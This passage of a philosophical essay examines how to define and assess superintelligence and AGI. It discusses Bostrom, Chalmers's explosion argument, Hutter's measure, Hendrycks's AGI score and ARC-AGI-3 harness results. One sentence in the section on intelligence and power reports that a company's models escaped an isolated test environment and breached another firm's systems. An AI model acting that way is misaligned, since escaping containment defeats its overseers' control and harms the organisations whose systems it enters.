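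A further question is what life would be like a thousand years after the first superintelligence. Bostrom described one outcome to Fitch as happy, long-lived civilizations spreading across the universe, and another as endless paperclips. It is hard to see what evidence would limit the possibilities, and people who describe them in detail are probably telling us mostly about themselves. Bostrom's interest in the future "in its own right" is reasonable for the first two questions but much harder to satisfy for this one.

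The date of arrival falls somewhere between modes 2 and 3. Almost every answer from "within a few years" to "never" has serious defenders, so the corridor, if there is one, excludes very little. One way to get more agreement is to claim less. Chalmers, for example, concluded only that superintelligence would arrive within centuries unless something such as a nuclear war or a deliberate ban prevented it. More people can accept this than a forecast for 2030, but it is much less useful to anyone who has to decide what to do this year.

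### Who is competent to judge

Even if a question has an answer, philosophers may be the wrong people to give it. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, argues that they should stick to certain kinds of question. Wilks, who worked in AI, says Hubert Dreyfus and Daniel Dennett did the field a great deal of good by questioning the basis of its methods. He contrasts them with Bostrom, who he thinks declared AI socially dangerous without a detailed diagnosis of its methods, goals and successes. To Wilks, *Superintelligence* reads more like science fiction than philosophical analysis. He gives some credit to Joseph Weizenbaum, who also warned of a danger, from the conversational program ELIZA, but had built the program first.

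Wilks complains that Bostrom imagines AI as a system that makes inferences in pursuit of goals, although the field had moved on to machine learning from large amounts of data. A practitioner is well placed to notice this. (The contrast has since become less sharp, because developers now use machine learning to train systems that pursue goals over many steps.) But other parts of Wilks's reply use no technical knowledge. He suggests that a superintelligence might revere humanity as its creator, since most religions have taught people to worship theirs, and he considers this at least as plausible as Bostrom's hostile machine. He bases this judgement on the history of religion and not on experience of building AI systems, which is odd if that experience is what qualifies someone to judge such matters.

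AI researchers also have their own reasons to avoid the subject. *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer 2016) describes how they received Bostrom's talk at a large AI conference in Phoenix that year. Oren Etzioni, who directed an AI institute, got a laugh by remarking that the talk contained no data, though he granted that this was inherent in the problem. Tom Dietterich, president of the field's main association, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test the idea. Conitzer, an AI researcher himself, traces this attitude to the field's history. Early researchers promised far too much and lost funding and respect when they failed to deliver, so their successors learned to avoid anything that looked like hype. This history helps explain why AI researchers said little about superintelligence, but it doesn't show that there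 was little to say.

Conitzer also reports that most AI researchers had dismissed the work that led to deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress, until the few who persisted began to get impressive results. Expertise in building AI evidently doesn't guarantee good forecasts of it, even over a few years. It doesn't help much with conceptual questions either. At a workshop during the same conference, the physicist Max Tegmark asked a panel whether they would want a virtual assistant to be conscious, and nobody took up the question. He then asked whether they would want it to feel pain. Some people suggested that pain might help it to learn, but nobody mentioned the large philosophical literature on conscious experience. Conitzer still wants AI researchers to take part in the debate, because it will otherwise go on without them and be less informed.

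Chalmers raised questions for both groups to work on. He asked whether there will be an intelligence explosion, how people could improve the outcome, and what place humans would have afterwards. He sorted the twenty-six commentaries on his paper by main subject, and about twelve were on whether machines would reach or surpass human intelligence. Of the nine academic philosophers who contributed, only three wrote mainly about that, while five wrote about consciousness or personal identity. The three commentaries on how to manage the outcome came from two AI researchers and an economist. In this symposium, at least, most of the philosophers kept to the kind of work that Wilks recommends.

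Philosophers can also help estimate likelihood by setting out the argument in numbered premises, so that opponents have to say which one they reject. Chalmers did this, but by his count only three of the seven wholehearted sceptics among his commentators engaged with his premises in detail. The premises are claims about brains, computers and technological progress, and philosophers need other people's evidence to know whether they are true. It therefore seems better to ask who is competent to judge each claim than whether Bostrom, or any other author, is competent to write about superintelligence.

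### Whether a definition already carries a value

Philosophers cannot easily avoid these disputes by offering only definitions, because definitions can also depend on what people value. The word "enhancement" already suggests an improvement, so calling a drug an enhancement partly answers whether people should want it. "Superintelligence" is less obviously loaded, but Bostrom's definition mentions "domains of interest", and somebody has to decide which domains those are. Dennett objected in his commentary that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be centred on humans and will distort what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, so a machine that scored far above us on it would still be enormously significant. This is a fair reply, but in making it he concedes that the choice of measure depends partly on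 human concerns.

The purpose of an assessment also shapes its definitions. Chalmers proposes to measure intelligence entirely by behaviour, because machines that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. This definition suits a study of how such machines would affect us, but it would be a poor choice for deciding whether it would be wrong to switch one off, since that may depend on whether the machine is conscious.

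Conitzer reports that Bostrom advises philosophers to postpone some of the "eternal questions" and concentrate on getting safely through the transition to a world with superintelligence. Conitzer doubts that these questions can be avoided so easily. Consciousness is probably hard to postpone, because anyone trying to make the transition go well has to know what a good outcome is, and a future full of machines that seem contented would be a success only if they are conscious. Other eternal questions, such as whether numbers exist, can probably wait, because deciding how to test an AI system doesn't require answering them.

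The three aims therefore depend on one another to varying degrees. An estimate of likelihood relies on a definition that reflects what the assessor cares about. The assessor can start with a provisional definition and change it if the evidence or the ethics shows that it leaves out something important. A verdict on an imagined outcome needs values and a coherent description but no forecast, while advice about what to do now nearly always needs at least a rough probability. The table separates the two because assessors often know only enough to give a verdict but write as though they could also give advice.

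| Aim | Knowledge needed | Conclusion allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | How people use the concept, and which cases are hard to classify | What would count as the technology, and which arguments trade on an ambiguity |
| Evaluation of an imagined outcome | A coherent description of the outcome and a defensible view of what is valuable | The outcome would be good or bad if it came about |
| Evaluation of a present decision | The same, plus rough probabilities or a set of scenarios with defensible limits | What to do now, if the advice holds across the remaining disagreement |
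| Likelihood estimation | A definition that observers could apply, and evidence about causes and trends | How probable the technology or its effect is, but not whether to welcome it |

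## Defining the hypothetical technology

People usually define a technology that nobody has built by what it would do, how it would work, how it would compare with humans, or what it would change in the world. Many definitions combine two of these approaches, but it helps to look at them separately because each suits some questions and makes others easy to overlook.

A definition by function describes what the technology would do. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so a superintelligence would have far more of this ability than any human. An assessor can use this definition without knowing how the machine will be designed. But because the definition doesn't specify a design, an engineer can't use it to judge whether such a machine could be built.

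A definition by mechanism describes how the technology would work. The term "molecular manufacturing" names a mechanism, so chemists can ask whether molecules would behave as it requires. Superintelligence might be defined this way as a computer simulation of a scanned human brain that runs much faster than the original. But an assessor who finds brain scanning infeasible may then conclude that superintelligence is infeasible too, even though another kind of machine might do the same things.

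Bostrom defines superintelligence by comparison with humans, as a machine that greatly exceeds them in "virtually all domains of interest". Readers grasp this quickly because they know roughly what people can do. But the comparison could be with an average adult, the best specialist in each field or a company of 10,000 people, and a machine might outperform the average adult long before it outperforms the company.

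A definition by effect describes what a technology would change. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines "replacement AI" as AI that performs almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people and so makes human labour economically obsolete. Governments would want to know whether such AI is coming. But a technology's effects also depend on wages, laws and customers. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once defined artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI of about human level, as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

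### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom's definition does not specify a mechanism, and in *Superintelligence* he distinguished three forms such an intellect might take. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any current system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

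Speed is the easiest to state precisely. A mind that ran 10,000 times as fast as a person's would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes, although its experiments on living cells would take as long as anyone else's. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, whose objections the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarizes, replies that speed is not intelligence, and that a dog would never beat a decent human at chess however fast it thought. His objection counts against inferring superintelligence from faster chips alone, but it doesn't affect Bostrom's definition, which starts from a mind that can already do what humans do.

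Hutter has doubts about the collective form. Ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but he sees no clear tendency for decisions to improve as more individuals take part. Quality is the hardest form to define. Hutter is confident that humans are more intelligent than dogs and not merely faster, "even if we cannot pinpoint exactly why". Arguments about machines we could not understand usually rely on this form, the least precise part of the definition.

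### What would explode

An "intelligence explosion" requires some quantity that could explode. Hutter thinks that Chalmers cleverly avoided saying what it was, and he proposes a measure that gives every agent a score between 0 and 1:

score = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−*K*) × *V*

Here *V* is the agent's expected performance in an environment, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes that environment. Simpler environments therefore count for more, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20. A program that can only play chess gets a low score because it fails in nearly every other environment.

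The score has a maximum, which belongs to an ideal agent called AIXI that no computer could run, so intelligence cannot grow without limit on this scale. Hutter uses chess to show that apparent growth depends on the choice of scale. If perfect play scores 1, a program that improves from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 seems to be levelling off. If we measure the same program by 1/(1 − score), it goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000 and seems to be exploding. Hutter finds the first scale more natural for chess, but adds that in the real world a tiny advantage might still decide who survives, much as split seconds decide a race.

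Observers might disagree about whether an intelligence explosion had happened. Hutter imagines a society of simulated minds whose computers keep getting faster. If the minds' surroundings speed up equally, they notice no change, while people outside soon cannot follow what is happening.

An assessor can avoid much of this trouble by defining an intelligence explosion by something that observers could measure, such as the time machines need to do research that now takes a team of people a year. If that time fell to a week and then to an hour, most people would call it an explosion, whatever the right scale for intelligence is.

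### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Critics object that "more intelligent" makes sense only if intelligence is one quantity, when it is a collection of different abilities. Psychologists have found some unity in human intelligence, since people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a standard model with a single general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

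These abilities do not necessarily go together in machines. Hendrycks and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, a combination that would probably indicate a neurological disorder in a person.

Defenders can reasonably reply that intelligence may be a confusing mixture of capacities, as long as technology can keep improving some of the important ones, which is how Goertzel (2015) summarizes Chalmers in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*. For an intelligence explosion, the important capacity is the ability to design better AI. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "recursive AI" for AI that can do all of AI research and development without human input, so defenders can restate the argument without the word "intelligence". But the restated argument covers only AI research, and extending it to medicine or persuasion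 requires evidence that machines' other abilities would improve too.

Bostrom's definition also doesn't require intelligence to be as unified as critics suppose. Suppose humans score 50 in both reasoning and memory, and a machine scores 90 in reasoning and 20 in memory. With equal weights, the machine averages 55, which is above the human score, but if memory counts three times as much, it averages only 37.5. A machine that scores 90 and 95 is above the human score under any weights. Disputes about weighting therefore matter much more for AI of roughly human level than for superintelligence. They still matter somewhat for superintelligence because the phrase "virtually all domains" in the definition allows exceptions, and an exception might be important.

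*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba 2025) objects to how people use the concept, arguing that the vagueness of AGI and superintelligence leaves room for unfounded claims. It does, but that is as much a reason to define the terms better as to drop them. David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, whom Goertzel discusses, think of intelligence as an open-ended process in which a system reorganizes itself along with its surroundings, rather than as the pursuit of a fixed reward. Bostrom's definition is compatible with this view because it doesn't mention rewards. An argument that superintelligence is dangerous because it would relentlessly maximize something therefore needs a further premise about how the machine works.

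### Intelligence or power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can rank different species on a single scale of intelligence. They also make the more radical objection that intelligence is the wrong thing to study, because AI's impact depends on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a machine's capabilities from its power in the same way, and they think that people can limit its power even as its capabilities grow.

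What an AI system can achieve depends on its resources as well as its abilities, so high test scores alone don't show that it could take over the world. A system that could design an excellent vaccine, for example, would achieve little without access to a laboratory.

A defender of the older concept can reply that intelligence helps to explain power. Gorillas are stronger than humans, but as Bostrom points out, their fate depends more on us than on them, and the reason is our brains. It also took intelligence to invent the tools that made modern humans powerful. And machines can sometimes gain access that people have not given them. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, recalls OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

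An assessor probably needs the concepts of both power and capability. Power is a better guide to what we should worry about, but a definition based on power alone would identify a dangerous machine only once it had become dangerous. To identify it earlier, people have to look at what it can do.

### A definition with a score

Hendrycks and colleagues have made the most detailed recent attempt to turn a definition into a measurement. They count an AI system as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. They adapt the psychologists' model into ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability has its own tasks, many based on tests for people. To test memory storage,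 for instance, a grader can check whether the system remembers the gist of a story. Anyone can grade the tasks by hand, so two graders may reach different totals.

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. The authors thought that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

These totals assume that the abilities have equal weight, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. If memory storage counted for 28% and the other nine abilities for 8% each, GPT-5's total would drop to about 46%. They compare a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest parts. Multiplying the ten scores would fit that comparison better than adding them, but both models would then score zero, which would hide the progress from one to the other. They sensibly recommend publishing the whole profile, since a system with a total of 90% could still be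 unable to remember anything new.

They also warn that developers can use one of a system's strengths to hide a weakness. For example, a system that cannot store memories can reread a very long record of its earlier work, which looks like memory until the record becomes too long. Whether to give credit for such workarounds became a practical question in September 2026.

### One machine with two scores

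The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn every skill that people can learn, just as efficiently. Its ARC-AGI-3 test puts an AI system into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring at launch. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions that a good first-time player needed by the number that the machine needed, and squares the result, with no bonus for beating the person. A machine that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 earns 1%.

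ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of results for Astra, each using a different harness, the software that connects the model to the test. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condensed older material when the conversation grew long.

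| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each harness suits a different comparison. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike. The Provider Adapter is closer to how customers use the model and to how people play, since people remember what they have just tried. OpenAI had argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that tests usually measure a model together with the settings around it.

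But not every harness is acceptable. The Decoder describes an earlier test in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6, with a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Most of the understanding evidently came from the people who built the harness. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but accepts general settings that are available to every customer. That seems right, because general settings will still be available when the system is given a new task.

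Comparing scores across harnesses is a mistake. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. The proper comparison is between that 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% with the same harness, which is still a very large improvement.

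People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score only 48% on the public games, because most people take more actions than the good player who sets the human standard. Astra's 62.7%, on a different set of games, is therefore not obviously below human level. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, which is about $139 a game even if it covered all 135 games in the benchmark at launch. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried.

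ARC Prize called the results a major milestone and a step change, but did not claim that Astra was AGI. It had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports only the 99.9% score, with a footnote about the harness, and concludes that the model "saturates" the test. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI.

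### Judging Astra by three definitions

If AGI means a system that can learn an unfamiliar game in no more actions than a typical person, Astra with the Provider Adapter is AGI or close to it, since it meets this definition on nearly every level. ARC Prize's definition is much broader because it covers any skill a human can acquire.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. Nobody has shown that GPT-6 Astra meets this definition. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares the definition with Astra's results, which include 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that requires automating whole workflows. These scores don't suggest that Astra outperforms people at most work, but they don't settle the question, because they measure how much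 Astra completed, not how often it beat a person. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, a test based on professional work.

Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, the answer is probably no. Astra can keep notes and search its earlier work when it runs out of room, but they would probably regard this as a workaround for missing memory. With no marks for memory storage, it could score at most 90%. An assessor who counted the notes as part of the system's memory might reach a different answer. This is the same dispute as the one about harnesses.

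People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may still agree on every fact about Astra. Whether Astra counts as AGI also doesn't determine how dangerous it is. OpenAI says Astra is good enough at hacking to meet the company's "Critical" threshold, whether or not it is generally intelligent.

### Signs of a bad definition

Some faults are visible even to a reader who knows little about the technology. One is a word that changes its meaning between premises:

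1. AI systems will become more intelligent than people.
2. More intelligent beings control less intelligent ones.
3. So AI systems will control people.

Premise 1 is most plausible if "intelligent" means good at solving problems on tests, and premise 2 if it means good at getting one's way. Readers can check for such a shift in meaning by replacing the word with its definition wherever it occurs. With "good at solving problems on tests" in both premises, the second becomes doubtful, since people who are good at tests often don't get their way.

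A definition can assume the conclusion it is used to support. If a superintelligence is defined as a machine that can defeat any attempt to control it, then it follows that nobody can control one. But this doesn't show that the machines companies are building will be uncontrollable, since people can still dispute whether any of them would fit the definition. Good's argument also relies on its definition, though less objectionably. His definition guarantees that the machine is better than we are at designing machines, but leaves open the hard question of whether anyone could build the first one.

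It is also a bad sign if the standard changes when a machine comes close to meeting it. Critics can raise the standard each time a system meets it, and companies can make it vaguer. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined term" a few days before Astra's launch. When reporters asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). No test could show that a system falls short of a spiritual concept. ARC Prize also plans harder tests now that Astra has done so well on its current one, but it at least said beforehand what a perfect score would not prove.

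## Testing whether the technology could be built

Once a technology is defined, an assessor can ask whether anyone could build it. The answer depends on what "could" means. A writer can show that a technology is possible in a very weak sense and leave readers believing that engineers could make it.

### Logical, physical and technical possibility

Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is physically possible if it is also consistent with the laws of nature, and technically possible if people can build it. A spacecraft that travels faster than light is logically possible but, as far as physicists know, not physically possible. A bridge across the Atlantic is physically possible, but nobody knows how to build one.

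Nordmann accuses promoters of nanotechnology of assuming that engineers can build whatever the laws of nature allow. He draws on the logician Alasdair Urquhart, who made a similar complaint about thought experiments in the philosophy of mind. Philosophers like to imagine a program that nobody can tell from a person in conversation. Urquhart pointed out that such a program can exist "in the purely mathematical sense" even if nobody could build a device to run it. Philosophers miss this difference when they ignore how much computing the program would need.

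Some machines can be defined exactly but never built. A crude example is a machine that stores a suitable reply to every possible conversation. If conversations run to 100 words and the vocabulary is 1,000 words, there are 1,000^100, or 10^300, possible sequences of words, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Even if nearly all the sequences are nonsense and the machine can leave them out, too many would remain to store. This rules out only one design, since today's chatbots hold conversations without storing a list of them.

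Technical possibility also changes over time. Landing on the Moon was physically possible in 1900, but nobody could have done it with the tools and knowledge of the day. A claim that people can build something therefore needs at least a rough date and some idea of the resources they would have.

An existing example is the best evidence that something is physically possible. Human brains show that matter can be arranged to produce human-level intelligence. No example of superintelligence exists, so the case for its possibility depends on arguing that brains are well below the upper limit of intelligence. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had reached that limit so recently. This seems reasonable, but it doesn't show how to build something more intelligent than a human.

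### Exploratory engineering

Engineers can sometimes calculate how a device would behave before anyone can build it. The American engineer Eric Drexler, who made molecular manufacturing famous in the 1980s, called this "exploratory engineering" and applied it at length in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). An exploratory engineer uses only well-established physics to design a device that present tools can't make. Where a figure is uncertain, the engineer assumes an unfavourable value and leaves a generous margin. The design can be slow and clumsy, because its purpose is to show that some device could perform at least this well.

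A molecular arm would have to put an atom in the right place even though heat makes everything at this scale vibrate. The typical size of the vibration is √(*kT*/*s*), where *kT* is a measure of thermal energy and *s* is the arm's stiffness. At room temperature *kT* is about 4.1 × 10^−21 joules, so an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would vibrate by about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart. If the arm were only a quarter as stiff, the vibration would double to 0.04 nanometres, still well below that distance. Heat alone therefore doesn't seem to rule out such an arm.

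Drexler had proposed "assemblers" that would build objects by holding reactive molecules in the right positions. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued against the idea in *Scientific American* in 2001. He said that an assembler would have to control all the atoms around the reaction site, that this would take more "fingers" than there was room for, and that the atoms would stick to the fingers. Drexler and his colleagues answered that assemblers needed no such fingers, and that ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins in living cells, work without them.

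In a second exchange, published in 2003, Smalley argued that an assembler modelled on living cells would be limited to the chemistry of life, which depends on water and can't produce steel or silicon chips. Drexler replied that his machines would work without water and would position molecules mechanically. Smalley doubted that pushing two molecules together would make them react as intended, and neither man persuaded the other.

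The dispute shows that a safety margin protects a design if a known quantity, such as the arm's stiffness, turns out worse than expected, but not if the designer left a problem out of the calculation. For example, an arm might hold a molecule in the right place and still produce the wrong compound. Ribosomes couldn't settle the dispute, because they prove that molecular machines can build proteins but not that other machines could build diamond. Smalley's position was also difficult, because he had to rule out every design to show that assemblers were impossible, and his objection about fingers applied only to a design that Drexler said he had never proposed.

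A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the subject in 2006 and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such systems might carry out, how fast, or with how many errors. It recommended experiments. Even a faultless calculation would not have covered the route from existing tools to the first assembler, which is a large part of technical possibility.

Exploratory engineering is even less useful for superintelligence. Engineers can calculate an arm's stiffness from its structure, but they have no theory for calculating a program's intelligence from its design. The closest they have to a design with predictable intelligence is a simulated brain on very fast hardware. If the simulation worked at all, speeding it up would produce something like Bostrom's speed superintelligence, but it is hard to establish that it would work.

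### Arguments from mere possibility

When people can't calculate how likely an outcome is, they often argue merely that it might happen. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls this a "mere possibility argument". For example, opponents of nanotechnology argue against developing it because it could lead to mind control, while supporters argue for developing it because it could lead to devices that clear blocked arteries.

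Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, accepts some such arguments. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol and is about to fire it at his own head for fun. "It might be loaded" is a good enough reason to stop him, even though nobody has any reason to think it is loaded, partly because he loses almost nothing by stopping. But people can invent an unlimited number of these arguments, since almost any action might set off a conflict that ends in war.

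Hansson proposes two tests. One, the test of alternative effects, is to check whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. For example, people might use insect-sized flying robots to attack others, but the robots might also gather intelligence that helps prevent a war. If the two possibilities are equally plausible and important, the argument against the robots based on possible attacks fails, though this doesn't show that people should build them.

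The test of alternative causes is whether the effect is just as plausible without the technology. Nanotechnology might widen the gap between rich and poor, but any other useful invention might do the same, so this is no reason to single out nanotechnology. The same test applies to the claim that people should build a superintelligence because it could cure all diseases. Ordinary medical research and more limited AI systems might cure many of them too, so a supporter has to explain what superintelligence would add.

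### Bostrom's passage under Hansson's test

Bostrom's 2006 passage, in which he called a 2050 without human-level AI "a big assumption", is a good case for the symmetry test.

Nordmann objects that a lack of certainty is no reason for belief, and compares Bostrom to creationists who say schools should teach their doctrine as one more unproven theory because biologists can't absolutely prove evolution. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because biologists have overwhelming evidence for evolution, whereas nobody in 2006 had comparably strong evidence that human-level AI would not arrive by 2050.

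Hansson meant his tests for arguments about what to do, so applying them to a forecast stretches them a little, but we can still ask whether the opposite possibility is equally well supported. As far as the passage goes, it is. Nobody could prove that human-level AI would not exist in 2050, but nobody could prove that it would, and a picture of 2050 that includes such AI also makes a big assumption. The passage therefore gives no reason to expect either outcome. Bostrom also moves rather quickly from denying that such AI is impossible or thousands of years away to taking 2050 seriously. Someone could agree with the denial and still not expect human-level AI until 2200.

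His stated conclusion, that people should consider human-level AI by 2050, still holds because they can consider both possibilities at once. The test is harder to pass when the argument is for spending money. If someone argues that spending a billion dollars on preparation might prevent a disaster, an opponent can reply that it might also draw attention and talent to building the machine. Each side would then need evidence that its possibility is more plausible. There is much more evidence about AI now than in 2006, and anyone who takes human-level AI by 2050 seriously can point to working systems instead of a lack of proof against it.

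### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers tries to show that superintelligence will come unless something gets in the way, which is a much stronger claim than that it might. His argument runs as follows:

1. Somebody will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So AI++ will arrive within centuries.

"AI" here means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is superintelligence. Chalmers qualifies each line of his argument with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Possible defeaters include a nuclear war, a ban, a shortage of resources and a lack of interest.

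### Reaching human level

Chalmers supports premise 1 mainly by arguing that people will be able to emulate a brain, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He reasons that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, that people will be able to simulate this machine, and that the simulation will be an AI.

Critics have denied each step. Awret (2012), in his *Introduction* to the symposium on Chalmers's paper, reports that the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield thinks the brain does not work by computation. Chalmers had already answered similar objections from others, arguing that if the brain relies on some unusual physical process, engineers could in principle build a machine that uses the same process, even if it isn't an ordinary computer.

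The claim that people will be able to simulate a brain is harder to defend. Chalmers says a simulation can follow the physics of any machine as closely as one likes. Urquhart's point applies here, because a brain contains roughly 10^26 atoms, and simulating each of them might need more computing than anyone could ever supply. The argument works only if a much coarser simulation is good enough, perhaps one that models only neurons, of which the brain has fewer than 10^11, and their connections. In his reply to the symposium, Chalmers guesses that people will be able to simulate cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allows another century for whatever else matters inside the brain and one more for a body and surroundings, and admits that these estimates are not science.

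Chalmers also argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom replied in the symposium that even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a billion billion, anyone who asked about it would be living on such a planet, so its evolution here is weak evidence that it evolves easily. Abilities that evolved separately in other animals, such as octopuses, are better evidence. Shulman and Bostrom thought the argument could be rescued, but Chalmers decided to give it a secondary role.

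Chalmers also listed machine learning as a possible route, and the most capable systems of 2026 came from it. Their performance now supports premise 1 more directly than the arguments from brain emulation and evolution do, though people still disagree about how close these systems are to human level.

### Going beyond the best human

Premise 2 depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is still only as intelligent as the original. But programmers can usually improve a program, and researchers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer.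 Chalmers thinks AI will either come from an extendible method or help people find one.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that premise 2 requires only a small extension. The extension may not be small by his definitions, because AI need only match an average human, while AI+ has to surpass the most intelligent human who exists. A method could be improved and still reach its limit between those two levels. However, it would be a strange coincidence if machine learning stopped exactly there, and computers had already passed the best humans in chess and other narrow fields. Premise 2 is probably the safest of the three.

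### From there to superintelligence

Premise 3 is Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers says it assumes a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design a machine 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on.

Suppose that superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, an example Chalmers uses. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, they reach that level in 49 generations. Chalmers recognizes that the gains might instead shrink, from 10% to 5%, then 2.5%. The table shows how much the total depends on how quickly the gains shrink. Every case starts with a 10% gain, and the totals are compounded.

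| How each gain compares with the one before | Highest level ever reached | Generations to reach 100 times human level |
|---|---|---|
| The same | No limit | 49 |
| 1% smaller | About 17,000 times human level | 65 |
| 3% smaller | About 26 times human level | Never |
| Half as large | About 1.2 times human level | Never |

Returns diminish in three of the four cases, but one of those still ends in superintelligence. Critics and supporters therefore both have to show whether returns will diminish fast enough to prevent it, and it is hard to see how anyone in 2010 could have told a decline of 1% from one of 3%. Timing matters too, because if each generation took two years, the 49 generations of the first case would take almost a century, longer than the "decades" in premise 3.

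Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. He says that a 10% gain would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to a larger gain next time. His example is Alan Turing, who may not have been far above average in his ability to design things, but who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important.

In his reply, Chalmers says that his whole argument may depend largely on this thesis, and he regrets that none of the commentators concentrated on it. He also repeats a parody that a teacher suggested to him. It defines a superteacher as someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Good's argument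 has the same form, so its supporters have to explain why designing AI is different from teaching. One answer is that pupils have human brains with a limited capacity, whereas designers can give a machine more hardware.

Chalmers's second defence is that speed and numbers might be enough even if machines could never think in better ways than the best humans. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. This argument would avoid most of the dispute about proportionality, though such a being might still have to wait for the results of its experiments.

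### What the defeaters leave

Pigliucci's best-known complaint about Chalmers's talk was that it left its terms undefined. On his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009), he also argued that Chalmers had extrapolated from growing computer power without understanding what causes intelligence. He accused Chalmers of shifting the burden of proof by asking why AI+ should not follow AI. He wrote that if a defeater is anything that might get in the way, the argument amounts only to the claim that superintelligence will come unless something stops it.

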